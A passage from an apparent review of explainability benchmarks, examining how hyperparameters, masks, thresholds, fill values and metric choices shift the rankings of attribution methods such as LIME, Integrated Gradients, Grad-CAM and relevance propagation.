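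The restructuring also changes how the methods rank. Excitation Backprop has the best mass accuracy on the original VGG-16 (0.68, against 0.65 for alpha2-beta1) but the worst on the restructured version (0.70, against 0.77). Both versions compute the same function, so a benchmark that lists only the propagation rules omits a detail of the network's structure that can change the ranking.

### Which settings move the average score

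Bansal and colleagues had already measured how much scores change for several other methods. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. Besides LIME and SmoothGrad, they tested Sliding Patch, which moves a grey or black square across the image and records the change in the output, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, removes the class from the prediction.

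The next table gives their results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The first number is the average score, and the second is the standard deviation of each image's score across settings, averaged over images. Lower is better for localization error and deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

| What varied | Localization error | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 to 800 samples | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
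| Sliding Patch: 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| Sliding Patch: 52 to 54 pixels wide | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Localization is by far the most sensitive of the three. A new random seed for LIME moves an image's localization error by about half its average value, but its insertion score by only 6 per cent. Even a one-pixel change in the width of the patch moves the localization error by about a quarter of its average. (The paper's text puts this at 10 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.)

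In the two Sliding Patch rows, the widest patches do better on insertion than the full range of widths but worse on deletion and localization, and the same is true for GoogLeNet. Tuning for insertion might therefore select a wider patch than tuning for deletion. The averages don't prove this, because a single width, such as 41, could be the best on all three metrics, and Bansal and colleagues don't list the scores for each width.

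These standard deviations describe single images, and much of the variation cancels out in the dataset average that a benchmark reports. If the effect of LIME's random seed is independent from image to image, averaging over 1,735 images reduces the standard deviation for insertion from 0.04 to about 0.001. Other settings shift most images' scores in the same direction, so their effects cancel out less. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels moved LIME's average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. By this rough estimate, the number of superpixels produces a standard deviation of about 0.13, more than LIME's lead of 0.10 over Meaningful Perturbation. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of optimisation steps mattered 74 times as much as the seed, and the blur radius 17 times as much.

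A benchmark designer can therefore mostly ignore the seed but should search over the number of superpixels, while a doctor reading one patient's map has to account for both.

No single value of a setting suits every image. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background and varied the width of the patch. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels left so much of it visible that the class score hardly changed, so the maps were blank. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches produced a region bigger than the ball. Tuning a setting over a whole dataset therefore means choosing a compromise, which may depend on the metric.

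Choosing settings by eye is also risky. With more samples, SmoothGrad's maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 looked cleaner, but they also became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient of the attack-resistant version, a different model. Someone who tuned for clean maps could conclude that the two networks work alike.

### Defaults that fail on the next model

If good settings carried over from one model to another, a benchmark designer could tune each method once and reuse those settings. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested whether the settings that control numerical accuracy carry over. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models that reach their predictions in different ways. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection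 of news articles. Networks trained on the same data differed only in their random starting weights, and they kept only the networks whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best network's.

They then explained each network's predictions with more and more samples, or steps for Integrated Gradients, until the maps stabilized. On the news articles, Integrated Gradients needed 25 steps for one network and 300 for two others, a twelvefold difference. For SmoothGrad, the number of samples needed varied between networks by at most a factor of three.

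The factor of twelve is only a rough figure because it spans the whole range the study tried, so the true ratio could be larger. The stopping rule is also unclear. Under the rule as printed, a network has settled if the next increase in samples fails to halve the average distance between repeated maps. For SmoothGrad on the news articles, that distance fell only from 0.0062 at 25 samples to 0.0044 at 50, so most networks should have settled at 25, but the published table lists none that did.

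KernelSHAP is a clearer example. On medical data with 30 features, the average distance between repeated maps was about 83,000 with 25 samples, probably because 25 samples cannot determine the 30 coefficients of its linear fit. With 50 samples, the distance fell to 0.45. On a dataset of dry beans with 16 features, the distance was 0.61 with 25 samples. Captum, the software library that Müller and colleagues used, defaults to 25 samples. A benchmark with this default would test KernelSHAP fairly on the beans but put it at a severe disadvantage on the medical data.

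These results support repeating the search for every trained network, as Gjølbye and colleagues do. However, they concern stability, and a stable map can still be wrong, including the plain gradient's, which is exactly the same every time.

### The network layer as a setting

Some choices, such as which layer to explain, affect the score so strongly that a search could exploit them. Grad-CAM, a popular method, weights the patterns detected in the network's last convolutional layer by their gradients. It therefore explains only the final part of the network, which is much easier than tracing the prediction back to the pixels, as Integrated Gradients does. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) proposed comparing methods at the same layers. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023),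 added deeper networks and relevance propagation.

They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and explained the score for one of the classes. A map's score is the share of its positive importance that falls in that class's cell, so an even spread gets 0.25. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may use one dog as evidence for the other, and the test would penalize a map that correctly marks both. In a stricter version, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between each class score and the other three cells, so any importance outside the class's own cell is certainly a mistake. The benchmark's mask then describes the model as well as the data, but only for a modified network.

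When the methods were compared at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially vanished, so the differences that earlier comparisons had credited to the methods were partly due to the layer. Rao and colleagues also found that relevance propagation could beat every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules, and that its results depended on the architecture. Smoothing Integrated Gradients maps improved their localization considerably on some networks and less on others.

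A search can set LIME's bandwidth, but the layer, though technically also a setting, should depend on what the user wants explained. If a benchmark tuned the layer separately for each method to improve localization, the search would tend to select late layers, which respond to whole objects. The scores would rise because the maps explained less of the network.

### When a single evaluation needs 50 models

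A similar problem arises in a different kind of attribution, which traces a prediction back to training examples instead of input features. Influence functions, the best-known approach, estimate how the output for a test example $z'$ depends on a training example $z_i$:

$$\tau(z', z_i) = -\nabla f(z')^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $L$ is the training loss, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction when the model's weights change. The gradients are taken with respect to those weights. The setting $\lambda$ limits how much the inverse can enlarge a gradient. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 10,000 if $\lambda = 0$, but only by 99 if $\lambda = 0.01$. In a direction with a curvature of 1, the same change in $\lambda$ reduces the multiplier by only 1 per cent.

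Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several data attribution methods on image and text models. Their metric, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether attributions predict a model's output when part of the training data is missing. The evaluator retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, records each retrained model's output for the test example, and checks whether the subsets' summed attributions rank the outputs correctly. Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each experiment and note that such metrics often need hundreds or thousands.

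For one version of influence functions, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. A comparison that used the lower value could easily have ranked this method below a weaker one.

The effect of one setting also depended on another. TRAK, a related method, saves time by compressing the gradients into fewer dimensions. Its inventors had noticed, but could not explain, that keeping more dimensions could lower the score. Wang and colleagues found that this happened only when $\lambda$ was too small, and that more dimensions helped when $\lambda$ was well chosen. Tuning one setting at a time could therefore have led to a choice of too few dimensions.

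Since few users can afford to retrain a model dozens of times to choose one number, Wang and colleagues looked for a cheaper guide. They compute

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output for a test example and $F$ is an approximation of $H$. All of this comes from the model that the user already has. The value of $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the procedure selects the $\lambda$ for which its average over test examples is closest to 0.5. In six experiments on four pairs of dataset and model, this choice generally scored much better than $\lambda = 0$ and was often close to the best value.

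The theory behind the guide gives a condition under which a larger $\lambda$ would still improve the score, but fully checking that condition requires retrained models. The threshold of 0.5 is an empirical shortcut, and 0.4 or 0.6 work about as well. Wang and colleagues derived the guide for the linear datamodeling score and tested it only on that metric. A user who wants to find mislabelled training examples, for instance, might need a different $\lambda$.

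### Tuning for faithfulness when there is no mask

For feature attribution, masks are usually scarcer than computing time. The hospital engineer who wants a low IME cannot tune for it on scans without masks, but could tune for a faithfulness metric and hope that IME improves as well. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this can work. The software it presents recommends attribution methods that fit a given model and tunes each one by grid search, by default for the faithfulness metric ABPC.

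Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to detect tumours in liver scans and tuned 14 methods for ABPC. They then compared the maps with masks drawn by doctors, which they had not used in the search. Mass accuracy and rank accuracy rose for most methods. LIME and KernelSHAP improved the most, which they attributed to a better division of the image into superpixels.

Here metrics from the two main families agree, but the test is weak because it compares tuned settings with defaults. If LIME's mass accuracy rose from 0.3 to 0.5 (invented figures), tuning for the mask directly might have raised it to 0.55 or to 0.8, and without that result there is no way to calculate how much mass accuracy was lost by tuning for a different metric. The masks also cover the whole liver, including healthy tissue, because the network may recognise a tumour partly from the shape of the organ around it. A map can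 therefore score well without picking out the tumour, so an engineer worried about false alarms on healthy tissue needs a stricter test.

LIME and KernelSHAP improved much more with tuning than the other methods did, so a ranking of all 14 at their default settings would have understated how well these two can perform.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a neural network to draw attribution maps, with the area under the insertion curve as its training objective, so the metric shapes the whole method and not just a few settings. They report that the maps also do well on other metrics, including robustness to small changes in the input and a test based on deletion. This suggests that optimising hard for one faithfulness metric need not worsen results on the others. But a benchmark that scores this method on insertion tests it on the metric it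 was trained for, and LIME, which has only its bandwidth to tune, cannot be fitted to that metric as closely.

### Searching for two objectives at once

A benchmark designer can search for configurations that do well on several metrics instead of one. The simplest way is to average the metrics, which requires choosing weights. The alternative is to keep the Pareto front, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on every metric.

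In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) built a tool that supports both approaches. Their model matches social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and the attribution methods mark the words that led to a match. One group of metrics measures faithfulness, and the other measures plausibility, which is agreement with the words that human annotators marked in 512 pairs of posts and claims. Higher scores are better for both. The table shows five of the 11 methods.

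| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 0.819 |
| GradientShap | 0.967 | 0.627 | 0.797 |
| Saliency | 0.966 | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.781 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 0.641 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend Occlusion, which has the best average of faithfulness and plausibility. The two scores have equal weight, but plausibility almost entirely determines the ranking because the 11 methods span 0.32 on plausibility and only 0.04 on faithfulness. GradientShap would overtake Occlusion only if faithfulness had more than 92 per cent of the weight. A designer who wants the two properties to count equally would first have to put them on comparable scales, and the choice of scale could change which method ranks first.

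The Pareto front doesn't depend on weights or scales. In the full table it contains only Occlusion and GradientShap, because for each of the other nine methods, at least one of these two is as good or better on both measures. The choice between them depends on how much faithfulness a user would give up for plausibility.

In the searches Kriš and colleagues ran, all three for a single combined score selected Saliency, while the four with two objectives split evenly between Occlusion and Saliency. The exhaustive search with two objectives found an Occlusion configuration with an average of about 0.80. The exhaustive search for a single score should have found it too, but it returned Saliency with 0.784. The two runs must therefore have differed in something besides the objective, such as the weights or the scaling of the maps, so these results don't show that the objective changed the winner.

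The searches with two objectives probably gave different results because some tried too few configurations. The two that selected Saliency each ran 14 trials, but seven were duplicates, so each tried only seven distinct configurations for 11 methods. They may never have tried Occlusion with good settings, or at all.

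## Benchmarks that keep the maps fixed and vary the metric

If a benchmark computes each map once and scores it with several metrics, any change in the ranking comes from the metrics alone. Retuning the methods for each metric also changes the maps, so a difference between the EMD and MSE rankings could then come from the maps, the metric or both.

In the six-pixel example, the two effects cancel out. Method A falls behind B when its map tuned for EMD is scored on MSE, and moves ahead again only after retuning. A beats B in both matched comparisons, so someone who saw only those would miss the metric's effect.

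Benchmarks with fixed maps therefore isolate the effect of the metric, but they can't show how much of a reversal retuning would undo.

### Four kinds of mask, with and without a threshold

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied both the mask and the metric. They used synthetic images of flat shapes, synthetic volumes of solid shapes, brain scans with tumours (BRISC2025) and chest scans of patients with COVID-19 (MosMed). They ran the attribution methods with default settings and compared four in detail: Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the finer map from Guided Backprop.

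From each region mask they derived three others: its boundary, the box around it, and a small marker near its centre. They then scored the maps on five metrics, each with one version for the continuous map and another for a map thresholded to keep only the top 10 per cent of pixels. One of the five, the background energy ratio, is the same as IME. They left it out of the rankings because it is exactly one minus another of the five. The other four are as follows.

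| Metric | Continuous map | Thresholded map |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Importance that map and mask share, divided by their combined extent | Pixels in both, divided by pixels in either |
| Pointing game | Share of importance inside the mask, after raising the scores to a power | Whether the top pixel lies inside the mask |
| Energy-based pointing game | Share of importance inside the mask | Share of the retained pixels inside the mask |
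| Hausdorff distance | Average distance from the mask to the importance | Largest distance from a pixel of either shape to the nearest pixel of the other |

Karagoz and colleagues standardised the scores for each metric and mask, then averaged them over the four metrics. They mainly examined which mask suits each method. However, the four methods' averages add up to zero for every mask, which shows that the scores were standardised across methods. The published figures therefore also rank the methods, and this table lists the winners.

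| Dataset | Version | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Continuous | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Flat shapes | Thresholded | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
| Solid shapes | Continuous | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
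| Solid shapes | Thresholded | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Continuous | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Thresholded | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | Continuous | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest scans | Thresholded | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Grad-CAM |

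Applying the threshold changes the winner in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset and mask. The largest change is on the solid shapes with boundary masks, where Integrated Gradients falls from first, with an average of 1.40, to last, with −0.80. On the brain scans with region masks, Grad-CAM rises from 0.14 to 1.21 while Guided Grad-CAM drops from 1.23 to 0.29. A likely reason is that Guided Grad-CAM concentrates importance on few pixels. The threshold always keeps a tenth of the image, so in a concentrated map it also keeps pixels with scores close to zero, and these then count as much as the highest-scoring ones.

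The form of the mask matters less on the medical data than on the synthetic data, where every row of the table has at least two winners. It never changes the winner on the brain scans, and it changes the winner on the chest scans only for thresholded maps.

Averaging over four metrics hides further conflicts between them. When continuous maps are scored against box masks by IoU alone, Grad-CAM ranks first on three datasets and Guided Grad-CAM on the chest scans. In all four cases, the method with the best average differs from the one with the best IoU. A box is large and uniform, so a broad map covers it better than scattered bright pixels do.

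The averages also count some evidence twice. If every method keeps the same number of pixels, thresholded IoU and the thresholded energy-based pointing game both depend only on how many of those pixels fall inside the mask, so they rank the methods identically on any given image. On the flat shapes with point masks, the other two thresholded metrics gave all four methods identical standardised scores, so the ranking depends only on the number of kept pixels inside the mask.

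The continuous Hausdorff distance has a more serious problem. The published formula is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\sum_i A_i\, d(g,i)$$

where $G$ is the set of mask pixels, $A_i$ the importance of pixel $i$ and $d$ the distance. It doesn't divide by the map's total importance, so a map with less importance gets a shorter distance. In the six-pixel row, map P marks both informative pixels and scores 4.2. A map with a single score of 1 on pixel 1, which is background, scores 2.5 and wins. Scaling both maps to sum to 1, as EMD does, reverses the order, to 1.17 for P and 2.5 for the wrong map. Unless the code rescales the maps in this way first, one of the four metrics favours sparse maps wherever they put their importance.

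Standardising the scores also removes the size of the original differences, so four methods that are almost tied get scores as widely spread as four very different ones. Karagoz and colleagues checked the continuous results by resampling the images 1,000 times. On the brain scans, with 1,000 test images, Guided Grad-CAM's average for boundary masks stayed between 1.42 and 1.43. On the chest scans, with masks for only 50 patients, Grad-CAM's average for box masks ranged from −0.88 to −0.13.

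They advise matching the metric to the method, for example by using IoU and region masks for methods that highlight whole regions. This can help someone who studies one method, but it would be a mistake in a comparison, because each method would be scored with a different metric, chosen to suit it.

### The height of the threshold

A benchmark can also keep every pixel above a fixed score instead of a fixed share of pixels, as Gjølbye and colleagues did with their threshold of 0.9. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how much the choice of threshold matters, using 500 photographs of skin lesions, a ResNet-18 that detects melanoma, and seven attribution methods. One of them, XRAI, sums Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image. The next table gives the IoU with the lesion mask for five of the methods. The last column is the area under the curve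 of IoU against the threshold, from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

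LIME moves from fourth to second to first as the threshold rises because its score stays the same while the others fall. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's use of superpixels, but XRAI also works with regions and its score varies. An exactly constant IoU suggests that the LIME maps contained only two values, in which case someone had already chosen which patches to show. LIME's rank would then depend on that choice as well as on the threshold.

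According to the abstract, the threshold alone can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points". This figure describes plain Integrated Gradients, whose area under the curve is 33 per cent below its IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 203 per cent above its IoU at 0.7. The method still ranked last at all three thresholds and on the area under the curve.

Aksoy recommends the area under the curve because it avoids choosing a threshold. However, averaging over thresholds is still a choice to weight them all equally, and the area depends on how each method distributes its scores between 0 and 1. For example, squaring every score in a map keeps the pixels in the same order, but a pixel that scored 0.6 now scores 0.36 and drops out at every threshold in between. This changes the area, but would not change the result of a rule that keeps the top 10 per cent of pixels.

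Rankings in this study also changed with lesion size under the same metric. A variant of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred images ranked second of seven on small lesions and sixth on large ones.

### Choosing among accepted settings of one metric

Picard and colleagues showed that changing the fill value alone can change how methods rank on a deletion test. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far a researcher could exploit such choices using only settings already used in other papers. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation, Saliency and KernelSHAP on a deletion test where a lower area under the curve is better.

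On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing the fill was enough to take relevance propagation from last place to first.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched over three settings: the number of pixels removed at each step (14, 28 or 56 for the small images), the fill (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur), and whether to normalise the map first. This gives 18 combinations. Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, which ordinary rescaling preserves, so normalisation should make no difference and probably only nine of the combinations are distinct tests.

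In one version of the search, which they call intra-manipulation, they picked the combination that gave a single method its best score. On MNIST, relevance propagation's score improved from 25.20 to 7.86, and the other two methods improved by similar factors. Much of this improvement probably comes from using fewer steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 at a time takes 14. The area apparently grows with the number of steps, since some published scores exceed 50, which 28 steps could not produce if the model's output is a probability. Halving the number of steps would then roughly halve every method's score.

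Inter-manipulation is more relevant to rankings, because all the methods share the same settings. The search looks for the setting $a$, from the set $A^*$ of accepted values, that most favours a chosen method $m$ over the others. Where higher scores are better, it solves

$$\max_{a \in A^*}\ F_m(a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F_{m'}(a)$$

where $F_m(a)$ is the score of method $m$. The winners were as follows.

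| Dataset | Usual settings | Settings favouring relevance propagation | Settings favouring Saliency | Settings favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Saliency | Relevance propagation | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
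| ImageNet (photographs) | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the chest X-rays, a researcher could make any of the three methods win. Two of those wins are narrow: Saliency beats KernelSHAP 19.61 to 19.99, and KernelSHAP beats Saliency 19.55 to 19.95, on 500 images and without standard errors. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first despite the manipulation, though its lead over KernelSHAP on ImageNet fell from 3.79 to 0.45. The manipulation did not optimize rank directly, so a search for first place might have found more reversals.

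### Averaging ranks over the settings

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods separately under every accepted setting and averages the ranks:

$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A^*|}\sum_{a \in A^*}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of methods and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under setting $a$, from 0 for the lowest score to $M - 1$ for the highest. With three methods, the ranks count as 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Lower is better on a deletion test. For the two MNIST settings above, Saliency averages $(0 + 1/3)/2 = 0.17$, relevance propagation $(2/3 + 0)/2 = 0.33$ and KernelSHAP 0.50. The paper reports these results for the full set of settings.

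| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

They conclude that relevance propagation and KernelSHAP are consistently better than Saliency. This is surprising because Saliency won 12 of the 16 comparisons in the previous table. The published values also contradict the rest of the paper. On FashionMNIST, relevance propagation averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, so it should have come second under every setting. But under the settings that favour Saliency, it came last with 43.80, behind Saliency at 31.83 and KernelSHAP at 37.36.

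A common programming mistake would explain the FashionMNIST column. Many sorting functions return the index of the method in each place rather than each method's rank. If the code averaged those indices, a constant 0.33 in the first row would mean that Saliency, the second method on the list, always came first. That agrees with the other FashionMNIST results, and the column's remaining averages and standard deviations also fit this explanation. Until someone recomputes the values, they are poor evidence that Saliency is the weakest of the three methods.

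The idea doesn't depend on these numbers, but it has drawbacks. Running every method under every setting multiplies the computing time, which is why Wickstrøm and colleagues used only 100 images for ImageNet. The ranks depend on which other methods are included, so they don't carry over from one study to another, and they don't show the size of the differences.

Someone also has to choose the set $A^*$, and could choose it to favor a particular method. Suppose the MNIST comparison used uniform noise and three strengths of blur, and all three blurs ranked the methods in the same order. Relevance propagation would then average 0.17 and Saliency 0.25, so adding near-duplicates of one setting would reverse their order.

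### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* presents a larger benchmark, LATEC, which scores 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics, with 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness to small changes and three for complexity. It covers images, medical volumes and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe an object's surface), with three datasets and three networks for each. The methods' settings were chosen by eye.

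On images, eight different methods rank first on at least one of the 11 faithfulness metrics. The table shows the ranks of five methods on some of these metrics, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Faithfulness estimate is the correlation between importance and the drop in the model's output. Region perturbation removes whole patches, and ROAD replaces removed pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours.

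| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | Region perturbation | ROAD | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientShap | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backprop | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 14.7 |

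Pixel flipping and deletion both remove pixels from most to least important, but differ in details such as the number removed at each step (224 for pixel flipping and 50 for deletion). Integrated Gradients ranks tenth on one metric and first on the other.

Occlusion's ranks are easier to explain. It does much worse on metrics that remove pixels in finer steps than on region perturbation, which covers patches of the image. Occlusion also computes importance by covering patches, so it performs nearly the same operation as region perturbation. A benchmark that used only region perturbation would therefore favour Occlusion in much the same way as tuning it for that metric would.

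To measure disagreement, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* tests whether a method's ranks on different metrics vary less than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, they varied significantly less in 44 per cent of cases on average, ranging from zero for Occlusion to 100 per cent for GradientShap. The other 56 per cent weren't necessarily random, because 11 ranks are too few to detect moderate agreement. On ResNet50, where 14 methods apply, random ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4.0. The actual standard deviation averaged 3.35, so the metrics agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

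The rankings were much more stable across datasets and networks. GradientShap's average faithfulness rank was about 6, 6 and 5 on the three image datasets, and LIME's was 13, 14 and 13. The ranks of Grad-CAM and similar methods varied more between networks, and those of layer-wise relevance propagation varied more between convolutional networks and transformers. Changing the type of data changed the rankings much more. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of all the methods on images (14.7) and the best on point clouds (5.2), which have far fewer features.

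Part of this stability comes from averaging each method's rank on a dataset over 11 metrics and several networks. The metrics often disagree, so large changes in rank on single metrics can cancel out in the average.

### Removing pixels from either end

Rankings look much less stable when each comes from a single test. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues scored eight attribution methods by removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. In the second test, a good map should keep the model's accuracy high for as long as possible. They ran both tests on 13 pairings of six convolutional networks with four datasets, for a total of 26 test cases.

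They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation and called a value above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The end from which pixels are removed | 0 of 9 |

Only the last row keeps the maps fixed. The other two indicate how much rankings change anyway when the maps come from a different network or different images. The cut-off of 0.8 is fairly strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the four it passes each shift by one, the correlation falls to 0.76, so "not strong" includes rankings that a reader would consider broadly similar.

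ROAD's fill was designed to make the two removal orders agree. Duan and colleagues tried it on four test cases and again found no strong correlation between the rankings for any two. Rankings did hold steady within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial photographs, the ranking after 200 epochs differed only slightly from those after 100 and 150. A benchmark designer can therefore worry less about exactly when training stops than about which network to use.

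The two removal orders can disagree without either being faulty. For example, a map might mark the hundred pixels the model relies on most and give zero to all the others, leaving them unordered. Removing the most important pixels first will make this map look excellent, but removing the least important first mainly tests how it orders the pixels it set to zero.

To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues count how often each method beats each other method. If $P$ is the share of test cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$, their scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

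$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

For example, 20 wins in 26 cases correspond to a score difference of $\log(20/6) = 1.20$. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight scores, so the scores generally fit them only approximately. The result is called Meta-Rank. Gradient-Input comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLift with 1.08, while the other five methods have negative scores. The gap between the top two is small, equivalent to Gradient-Input winning about 56 per cent of the time.

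Combining many cases removes the influence of any one network or dataset, but not of a choice that all the cases share. On a linear model with a zero reference, the top three methods all rank the inputs in the order that scores best on a deletion test that replaces them with zero. If all 26 cases replaced pixels with zero, as such tests often do, the leaderboard may partly reflect that choice.

### Dummy maps as a check on the metrics

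When two metrics disagree, they may be measuring different properties, or at least one may be measuring its intended property badly. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, looked for a way to distinguish these cases. They scored nine attribution methods on 14 metrics, and added three dummy maps that ignore the model: random noise, a Sobel edge filter, and a smooth bump in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs.

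Metrics of different kinds, such as faithfulness and complexity, were not significantly correlated on the two ImageNet networks, as one would expect if they measure different properties. The central bump shows why these properties need separate scores. It never changes, so it gets the best score of all on two of the robustness metrics. Those scores are correct by the metrics' own definition, even though the map explains nothing.

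Although faithfulness metrics are supposed to measure the same property, no two were significantly correlated on every network and dataset. All three dummy maps should do badly on these metrics, but no metric ranked all three low in every case. On ResNet-50, two metrics ranked the random map well. A third metric ranked the bump first or last, depending on the dataset.

The random map is the strongest evidence against the test. It contains no information about the image or the model, so its good rank must come from the test itself. Blacking out pixels all over a photograph may confuse a network faster than cutting one hole in it, which would explain the rank. The other two dummies are weaker evidence. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and networks respond to edges, so removing the centre or the outlines first may well remove what the model relies on.

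Stassin and colleagues also changed the fill between black, white and two kinds of random value. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of maps the same way and −1 if they reverse every pair. For pixel flipping, $\tau$ between rankings with different fills was sometimes below 0.2. With 12 maps and no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.2 means that the two rankings disagree on the order of about 26 of the 66 pairs. They recommend reporting results with several fills.

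Agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee their quality either. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* reports almost perfect agreement among its three complexity metrics but questions them because all three ignore where the pixels are. A hundred bright pixels in one block get the same score as a hundred scattered across the image, although most people would find the block easier to understand. A metric can also be insensitive to its own settings and still be poor. Selectivity, the faithfulness metric that Stassin and colleagues found most stable, kept $\tau$ above 0.85 whatever the fill, but it was one of the two metrics that gave random noise a good rank.

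## Protocols for comparing tuned methods fairly

A benchmark designer has to fix every method's settings before computing any attribution maps, and the metrics' results differ too much for that choice to be neutral. Most published benchmarks avoid the problem by not tuning the settings.

### How current benchmarks choose settings

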